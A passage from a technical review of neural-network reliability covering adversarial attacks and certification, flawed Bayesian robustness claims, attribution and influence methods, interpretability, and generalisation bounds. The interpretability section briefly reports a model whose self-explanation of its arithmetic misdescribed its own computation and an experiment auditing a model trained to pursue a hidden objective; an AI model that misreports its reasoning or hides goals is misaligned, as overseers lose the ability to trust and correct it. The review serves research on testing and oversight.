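| 4/255 | 85.7 | 62.1 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 42.4 |

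Even a change of two brightness steps per value lowered this network's accuracy by 13 points. Protection against larger changes also lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

The plain one-step method worked about as well at the two smaller budgets. At 8/255, it produced networks that correctly classified 84.9 per cent of unaltered photographs but none under AutoAttack. The networks had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training, so a developer who tested them with that attack could have mistaken them for robust.

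Robust accuracy has risen slowly with longer searches and more data. On RobustBench, an early adversarially trained network from 2018 classified 44.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of up to 8/255, and the best entry from 2020 reached 65.9 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent in 2024, a record at the time, by training on 300 million synthetic images. The best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was then close to 100 per cent.

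To find out whether scale would close that gap, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images and fitted the loss to a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. In the fitted version, E also depends on how realistic the synthetic images are. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and this one assumes today's methods, but it suggests that relying on bigger networks alone is a poor plan.

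Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would agree with the original labels only about 90 per cent of the time. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and changes within the allowed limit can make a horse unrecognisable. A network that gives such an image a new label has arguably made no mistake, so part of the gap between 74 and 100 per cent is due to the test. Language models also fail on deliberately altered inputs, and the computation needed to protect even small image classifiers has led some researchers to doubt that adversarial training is practical for models as large as language models.

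### Proof that no attack exists

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. Certification gives a lower bound by proving that no change within the allowed size can alter the network's prediction for a particular input.

Interval bound propagation computes a range of possible values for each unit in the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 on two inputs with values 0.5 and 0.2, and each input can change by up to 0.1. The inputs then lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's sum, normally 0.8, must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and so on to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change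 can make the network err.

The ranges widen more than they need to because the method treats units as if they varied independently. If two units both equal an input between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow any value from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width grows over many layers, until the method can no longer certify networks that are safe. Linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the input, are tighter but take more computation.

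Randomised smoothing treats the network as a closed box. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input only moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was. If the most common answer has a probability p above one half, it can't change as long as the total length of the alteration, √(Σ δ_i²), is less than

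σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 the safe length is 0.58. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally can move each by no more than 0.58/√3,072, or 2.7/255. That is a third of the usual budget. More noise gives a longer radius but makes the images harder to classify. As Feng and colleagues remark, certified guarantees hold only for much smaller changes than those in the standard attack tests.

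Because p is estimated by sampling, the developer has to use a lower confidence limit for it, so the certificate holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. The guarantee is strictly frequentist, and the network being smoothed has a single set of weights.

### The case for natural protection

Arbel and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian network's uncertainty naturally protects it against adversarial examples. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical argument for a similar claim about attacks that follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

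Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, most of which look like static. Assume a network has far more weights than it needs and so much training data that its loss is zero everywhere on this surface. Moving along the surface then doesn't change the loss, so any slope in the loss at an image must point off the surface. The data don't determine how the network behaves off the surface. Therefore, for every set of weights that gives a particular slope in that direction, another set fits the data equally well and gives the opposite slope. If the prior favours neither set, both have the same posterior probability, and their slopes cancel when averaged over the posterior.

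In a toy version, images have two values, and the second is zero in all the training data. One network outputs x₁ + 5x₂ and another x₁ − 5x₂. Raising x₂ by 0.1 shifts the first output up by 0.5 and the second down by 0.5, but leaves their average where it was. A point-estimate network that ended training at either of the two would be vulnerable. (Weight decay would also solve this toy problem, by shrinking the weight on x₂ to zero. In deep networks it evidently does not, given how badly normally trained ones do.)

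Although every network has an opposite, the two don't necessarily have equal weight in the posterior. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same team proved the cancellation for infinitely wide networks, which behave as Gaussian processes. The proof requires the exact posterior and a perfectly flat surface. They expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because nearby training images influence a prediction most. They also point out that individual networks can remain vulnerable, because only the average slope vanishes.

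Another limitation is that a zero slope at an image describes only infinitely small changes. The slope can be steep a short distance away, within the range that an attacker is allowed to change the image. Izmailov and colleagues showed that the effects of larger changes, such as noise on constant pixels, need not cancel in a Bayesian average. Their result is consistent with the zero-slope result but closer to what an attacker does.

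### Attacks that did not work properly

The experiments seemed to confirm the theory. On MNIST digits, the team's Bayesian networks stayed above 93 per cent accuracy under attacks that normally ruin a classifier. Feng and colleagues examined the published code, corrected the attacks and ran them again, with these results in per cent:

| Posterior method | One-step attack, as reported | One-step attack, corrected | Repeated attack, as reported | Repeated attack, corrected |
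|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

In the reported figures, a repeated attack appeared to do slightly less damage to both networks than a one-step attack. This is a warning sign, because a repeated attack is stronger.

Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code. It averaged the slopes of the separate sampled networks instead of using the slope of the loss for their averaged prediction, which is what the user sees. It also applied the softmax function twice, which distorted the loss used by the attack. A second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. Finally, very large class scores caused numerical overflow, and the computed slope was exactly zero for many images. An attack that follows a slope of zero leaves the image unchanged, so the network still classifies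 it correctly.

They found similar mistakes behind two other claims of Bayesian robustness. In one, an influential 2018 result, dropout's epistemic uncertainty seemed to identify adversarial photographs of cats and dogs, but it did no better than chance after the corrections. Feng and colleagues recommend checking for such errors by continuing to raise the budget. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with a 7, so if a network still seems robust at very large budgets, the attack isn't working.

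They do not dispute the theorem itself. But their own tests, with four ways of approximating the posterior, give no sign that its protection reaches networks of practical size. These are the results for a four-layer convolutional network, again in per cent:

| Method | Digits, unaltered | Digits, attacked | Clothing, unaltered | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.26 | 0.57 | 92.33 | 6.73 |
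| Dropout at prediction time | 99.39 | 0.52 | 93.04 | 5.37 |
| Variational inference over weights | 99.21 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 5.50 |
| Variational inference over functions | 99.27 | 0.60 | 92.58 | 5.45 |
| One set of weights | 99.34 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 8.02 |

The single network did no worse than the Bayesian averages. On CIFAR-10, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires too much computation, the other three Bayesian methods kept between 4.2 and 5.3 per cent accuracy. Poor approximation of the posterior is unlikely to explain Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's failure, though it could explain that of the other three. This pattern would be expected if the plausible sets of weights all rely on the same fragile features.

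A Bayesian network that errs under attack might still be useful if it were visibly uncertain about its errors. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5, random rejection 50, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first 12.5. Against an attack designed to change both the network's answer and its uncertainty, three of the four methods scored between 17 and 28 on images of digits. The fourth, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, scored 60 on digits but only 41 on clothing. The networks were often more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones.

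Small deliberate changes can also stop a network from detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), such changes raised a Bayesian network's uncertainty about digits and lowered it for images from another dataset, until the two levels of uncertainty were almost indistinguishable.

More recent Bayesian work accounts for the attacker during training instead of relying on the posterior alone. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the ordinary likelihood with one that assumes the worst permitted change to each input. The resulting posterior was consistently more robust to attack than the classical one, though this was shown only for linear regression. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also builds the attacker into the training of Bayesian networks, and its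 tests include the two-stage attack of Feng and colleagues. Both papers use the main idea of adversarial training, which also works for a single set of weights.

### Certifying a distribution of networks

Because faulty attacks caused so much of the confusion, proofs are especially valuable here. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, certify a lower limit on the share of the posterior that is safe:

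P_safe = Prob_w( f_w(x) is acceptable for every x within the budget )

Their algorithm draws a set of weights from the posterior and puts a box around it, with a small range for each weight. It then runs bound propagation with ranges for the weights as well as the inputs. If all outputs within the resulting bounds are acceptable, every network in the box is safe. The algorithm repeats this for other boxes that don't overlap and adds up the posterior probabilities of the safe boxes.

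The large number of weights makes this difficult. If the posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7 per cent of the distribution for one weight, but only 7 per cent for a thousand weights. For a million weights, the box would have to extend about five standard deviations to contain half the posterior, and wide ranges make the bounds loose. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless obtained useful bounds within minutes for networks with millions of weights, on tasks that included digit recognition and aircraft collision avoidance.

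A high P_safe also limits how far a permitted change can lower the averaged prediction for the right class. If 90 per cent of the posterior gives the right class a probability of at least 0.8 for every permitted change, the average can't fall below 0.72. The method lets a developer check a Bayesian network chosen for other reasons, but it doesn't make that network more robust than an ordinary one. The same kind of proof is simpler for an ordinary network because its weights don't vary.

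### When nobody is attacking

Most hazards in safety-critical systems involve no adversary. Dirt on a lens isn't chosen to cause an error, and by the earlier arithmetic, a random change has much less effect than a chosen one. Robust accuracy also doesn't cover the natural changes that cause trouble. Fog alters most pixels by far more than 8/255, so even a network with perfect robust accuracy for changes up to that size could fail in fog.

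When someone does have a motive, the standard tests give the attacker advantages that are hard to get in practice. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the network and can change every pixel directly. Someone who wants to mislead a car has to alter a physical sign, which the camera captures from varying distances and angles and in varying light.

In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, reported on published attacks of this kind against the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but most did not work on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic literature had suggested.

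One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack meant to hide a stop sign has to work in every frame as the car approaches. An attack that hid the sign in 95 per cent of frames, independently each time, would succeed in 30 consecutive frames only about one time in five. Real frames are not independent, so the attacker's true odds could be better. But memory can help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false recognition may be enough.

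## Can anyone tell why a network gave its answer?

A developer who could see what a network relied on would catch, before release, shortcuts that testing on held-out images does not reveal, such as a skin-lesion classifier's reliance on surgical ink. A radiologist or pilot who disagrees with a network has minutes or seconds to decide whether to overrule it, and wants to know what it responded to in that case. An accident investigator has months, and wants to know what would have changed the output and which training data produced that output.

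Anyone with a network's weights can repeat every calculation that produced an output, but nobody can check a diagnosis by reading through a billion multiplications. Explanation methods therefore reduce the calculation to something short, such as a coloured map or a list of training images, but these summaries can look convincing and still misdescribe the network.

### Heatmaps and influential examples

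Attribution methods give each input value a share of the credit for the output. The obvious measure is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that value, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

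Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and averages the gradient of the output F along the way:

attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the real input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The calculation needs 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

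With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0, so its attribution is zero however much the network depends on it. A collapsed lung shows up on an X-ray as a dark area, so the pixels that show it can receive little or no attribution.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that works on the last convolutional layer. That layer produces small maps, each showing where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to weight each map by its importance to the class, then sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarse. With 7 by 7 maps and an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a 32-pixel square. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the map by multiplying it by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

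Influence functions trace a prediction to training examples instead of pixels. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this older statistical tool to neural networks. It estimates how the loss on a test image z_t would change if the developer removed one training image z and trained again:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(z_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The same reasoning predicts the change in the weights. For example, if a model with a single weight is fitted by squared error to 100 numbers with a mean of zero, the fitted weight is that mean. If one of the numbers is 10, the method predicts that removing it will move the weight to −0.100. The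 exact value is −10/99, or about −0.101.

### Maps that barely change when the network does

An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, yet on a photograph of a bird it produces a picture similar to a heatmap that looks right because it covers the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether the maps depend on the network. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

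When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change, so they could not help a developer find out what the weights had learned. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layer was randomized, but the outline of the bird remained visible because the method multiplies by the input. Someone who judged the map by eye could mistake a randomized network's explanation for a sound one.

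A short companion paper to *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that, in the original user studies, Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made identical predictions. Perhaps its Grad-CAM component, which does depend on the weights, carried enough information for that comparison. The studies do not show that users could have told a sound network from a ruined one.

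*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. On composite images, in which only one of two objects determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each trained network and passed. A method may fail on ordinary photographs partly because the object fills the frame, so any sensible map would cover it. Researchers still use the test, for example on a transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but it can only rule a method out, because a map that depends on the weights may still mislead.

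### Why the shares do not answer the question

Suppose two networks each predict a patient's risk from one measurement on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline measurement is 0 and the patient's is 0.8. Both networks predict a risk of 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 for the patient. Network A's prediction rises steadily and keeps rising past 0.8, while network B's rises to 0.9 at a measurement of 0.4 and then falls. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the predictions for the patient and the baseline, so the measurement gets an attribution of 0.5 in both networks. But a slightly higher measurement would increase A's prediction and reduce B's, so a doctor who takes the 0.5 to mean "higher is worse" would be wrong about B.

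Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result. It covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients qualify, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features. Take any two ways that the output might behave near the patient, such as rising or falling. For a class of models as flexible as neural networks, there are always two models that behave in these two ways and have identical attributions. Any rule that reads the behaviour off the attribution then satisfies

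specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. In this setting the plain gradient does better, provided that the question is about a small enough change.

This theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which is a harder test than asking about a whole region, as a radiologist would.

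Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took SHAP values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but the theorem shows that this does not follow. They propose testing the network directly instead. To find out whether a hospital's watermark affects a prediction, an engineer can change the watermark and run the network again. For ten pixels and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. This takes little computing for a developer before release, but it works only if someone suspects the watermark.

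The axioms behind integrated gradients were meant to establish which attribution is correct. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that do single the method out. But a doctor who wants to know what would change a prediction has no particular reason to want attributions that sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline.

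### Tracing an error to its training data

Influence estimates have a clear standard of truth, since a developer can remove the example and retrain. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did this for the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, and measured how well the estimated ranking agreed with the real one. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. These are the results for networks trained with weight decay, for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a middling loss:

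| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Koh and Liang had shown that the method worked on networks like the small one, which has 2,600 weights. The correlations were below 0.15 for a 50-layer network on ImageNet.

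Some of the poor results for influence functions come from the way they were tested. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, so removing one has little effect. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes through all the images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing an image. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the experiments because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

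Another problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a unique best set of weights. A large network has many equally good sets, so the loss is flat in some directions, H has no inverse and the formula is undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains. In practice, researchers replace H with a related matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that this changes what the formula estimates. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which uses this version, the result approximates what would happen if one adjusted the trained network to do better or worse on a single example while penalising any move away from its present weights and outputs. That may help an investigator find suspicious training data, but it does not establish that the network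 would have avoided the error without that data.

A posterior over the weights is also broad in flat directions, and a Gaussian prior, like weight decay, adds a constant to the diagonal of H. In a tiny network that sorted irises by species, weight decay raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97. So a prior can make one kind of explanation more accurate, though that network had a single set of weights. But for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the correlation on the highest-loss image was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

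### Readable models or proven ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that are interpretable by design, not with opaque models that are explained afterwards. If an explanation matched the network on every input, it could replace the network. Any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and the user does not know which. She also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

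Rudin's case is strong for tables of meaningful measurements but weaker for raw images, where a pixel means nothing by itself. For images, her group built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical patches from the training set, so a doctor can see which earlier case the network matched. But the network computes similarity from learned features, so the doctor can't tell in what respect it treats two patches as alike.

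Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposing view in the same year, arguing that doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked because they had evidence that it did. A Swedish trial of mammography screening, whose first results Kristina Lång and colleagues published in 2023, is an example of such evidence for software. It randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by a neural network. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the supported group and 203 in the other, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower in the supported group. The software marked suspicious areas, but nobody had to know why it scored them as it did.

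A trial like this is better evidence for deciding whether to adopt a tool than any published heatmap. However, it covers only one version of the software, on the machines and patients in the trial. It doesn't show whether the software will work under other conditions, which is what developers want to find out when they look for shortcuts.

Heatmaps also do not reliably help clinicians overrule a bad prediction. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians short case histories with chest X-rays. Their diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate without help. With predictions from a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. Adding heatmaps that showed the model was using irrelevant features raised it only to about 64 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

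### Looking inside large models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the calculation a network performs. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, hoping that each feature has one meaning. They then trace which features affect which others, and test the resulting diagram, or circuit, by changing a feature and seeing how the output changes.

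In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described circuits in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but the circuit used one path to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit.

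Causal tests support these explanations, but the explanations are far from complete. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It analyses a more readable substitute for the model, and the substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

Evidence that this helps with safety is weaker. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, some using sparse autoencoders, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment does not show how much the autoencoders helped. In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse-autoencoder features were worse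 at detecting harmful requests than a simple linear classifier fitted to the same internal values. The team gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They list features that change with the random seed as a known fault of sparse autoencoders, and false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of the field. A safety argument usually has to show that something is absent, such as any circuit that would make a model misread a stop sign. Tracing one circuit shows only that this circuit is present, and a method that accounts for a quarter of prompts cannot rule out dangerous circuits in the other three quarters.

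### Does a prior make a network readable?

Arbel and colleagues claim that priors and a function-space view, which considers functions instead of weights, make networks easier to interpret, but they do not test this. Sheinkman and Wade make a similar claim, but their experiments measure prediction error, coverage and running time rather than interpretability.

Developers of Bayesian networks are not the only ones who have to think about noise, since training a point-estimate network with squared error also involves an assumption about it. Arbel and colleagues count thinking about noise among the benefits of choosing a prior, but assumptions about noise belong to the likelihood.

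Priors over weights are hard to choose because a single weight has no readable meaning. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 0.2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Multiplying the first by ten and dividing the second by ten gives 2 and 0.05, and if the unit has no constant term, the network still computes the same function. Yet a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes the first pair 6.4 times as probable as the second. No doctor could say which pair is more plausible, because they make identical predictions. Antorán Cabiscol's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), argues for Bayesian methods but accepts that this opacity makes handcrafting informative priors for weights a lost cause. Sheinkman and Wade want priors that can be set according to the task, but in their own experiments they scale the weights' variance to the width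 of the layers to keep wide networks from diverging, so the prior depends on the network's size and not on the task.

The function-space view helps more with explanation. With a Gaussian process, a designer can state that the right drug dose varies smoothly with body weight, and a pharmacologist can disagree. In regression, the mean prediction is also an exact weighted sum of the training outcomes, so a doctor could look up the earlier patients whose outcomes have the most weight, without having to estimate their influence.

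Much of this is lost when the Gaussian process comes from a deep network. Antorán Cabiscol's method approximates a trained network by a model that is linear in its weights. This model is equivalent to a Gaussian process that treats two inputs as similar if changing the network's weights slightly would affect its output in similar ways for both. For the 50-layer network in the thesis, comparing two inputs this way involves 25 million numbers. The doctor would get a list of similar patients but no explanation of why they are similar, which is also the problem with Rudin's image patches.

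Averaging over weights can blur an explanation. Because integrated gradients are linear, the attribution for an averaged prediction is the average of the separate attributions. If one plausible network relies entirely on a shadow in the lung and another entirely on a hospital's marker, the combined map splits the attribution equally between the two features, which describes neither network. Showing the maps separately would be more useful, because the radiologist could see when networks reach the same answer for different reasons.

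A measure of uncertainty cannot give that warning. It misses a shortcut that all the plausible sets of weights share, and where they disagree, the radiologist learns that the case needs another look but not which part of the image to check. Antorán and colleagues tried to partly solve this problem in 2020 with CLUE, a method that searches for a small, realistic change to an input that would make a Bayesian network more certain. CLUE might show that a smudged stroke makes a handwritten digit ambiguous, but it would not explain why the network rates a 4 as more likely than a 9.

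## Can theory or testing say in advance how often a network will err?

A hospital might accept a network that nobody can explain if someone could show that it errs on fewer than one scan in a thousand. A developer can try to prove such a limit, called a generalisation bound, from the training data, or measure the error rate on examples kept out of training. A proof would let the developer train on those examples too, and it might explain why a network that fits its training examples perfectly still works on new ones.

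### Why the size of a network is a poor guide

Classical bounds limit the gap between a network's error rate on its training data and its true error rate, which is its rate on new data from the same source. The limit depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. One measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate the three corners of a triangle however they are labeled, but no set of four points has this property.

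The VC bound on a neural network's error rate is vacuous until there are about as many training examples as the network's VC dimension, which is typically at least its number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that 72 units in the first layer are too many for the MNIST digits. Each unit has one weight for each of 784 pixels, so the layer has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 training images.

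Rademacher complexity measures a function class's flexibility by how well it can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. Each input gets a random label of +1 or −1, and the function in the class that best matches the labels gets a score, which is 0 if it matches half of them and 1 if it matches all of them. The complexity is the average of this best score over many random labellings. The bound adds this average to the training error, so a class that can fit any random labels gets a bound of at least 100 per cent.

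In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained as usual. A network with 1.6 million weights fitted all the random labels but classified 9.8 per cent of the test images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted the training set perfectly but classified 85.8 per cent of the test images correctly. Training on random labels took only a few times longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

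A classical bound adds the training error to a number that depends only on the network and the amount of data. Both terms were the same in the two CIFAR-10 experiments, so the bound was too. It must be at least 90 per cent to hold for the random labels, so it is also at least 90 per cent for the network whose actual error rate was 14 per cent.

Weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. The same network still fitted them with weight decay on, though AlexNet, an older design, did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that training is not confined to a small, simple part of what a network could compute, because a learner confined to simple functions would have had a high training error on the random labels.

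More refined bounds cover only the networks that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights. In one setting, as the number of training images m grew, test error fell roughly in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by about 70 per cent and the bounds would grow more than sixfold. This setting used one image per training step, and the bounds scaled better with larger batches.

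Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that the underlying technique, uniform convergence, can fail. It requires the training error and the true error to be close for every network in the class at once. In one example, a network learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on, in 1,000 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.1. It did well on new random points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points are an ordinary sample for this task, but the network misclassified all of them because its boundary bulged around each training point.

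Uniform convergence can ignore a small share of unlucky datasets, but they must be the same ones for all networks. Here each trained network has its own dataset on which it is always wrong, so ignoring a few does not help. Even the tightest bound of this type is therefore close to 100 per cent for networks with almost no true error. The result does not cover training with weight decay. It also does not rule out useful bounds on networks after compression or added noise, which may smooth out the bulges.

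### Paying only for what was learned

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the size of the class with a term that measures how much a network learned from the data. They start from the case of a network fixed before anyone sees the n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that network's true error is at most its observed error plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

If the developer instead chooses among N networks after seeing the data, the bound must hold for all of them at once. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among them adds ln N to ln(1/δ). A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million, and with 60,000 examples the bound on the error rate exceeds 1,300 per cent.

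The developer can divide δ unequally. A network h that seemed likely in advance gets a larger share P(h), and its price is ln(1/P(h)) instead of ln N. Equal shares bring back the counting bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. PAC-Bayes extends this from single networks to distributions over weights. The developer fixes a distribution P before seeing the data and may choose another, Q, afterwards. The proof has four steps:

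1. For one fixed set of weights w, let Δ(w) be the true error minus the error on n random examples. Large gaps are rare. The average of exp(2nΔ(w)²) over all the datasets one might draw is at most 2√n, provided that n is at least 8.
2. The limit still holds after averaging over weights drawn from P, because P does not depend on the data. This average can therefore exceed 2√n/δ for no more than a share δ of datasets.
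3. For any function g of the weights, its average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) under P. Setting g = 2nΔ² gives a limit of KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) on the average of 2nΔ² under Q.
4. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root therefore limits the average gap.

The result, with both errors averaged over Q, is

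true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

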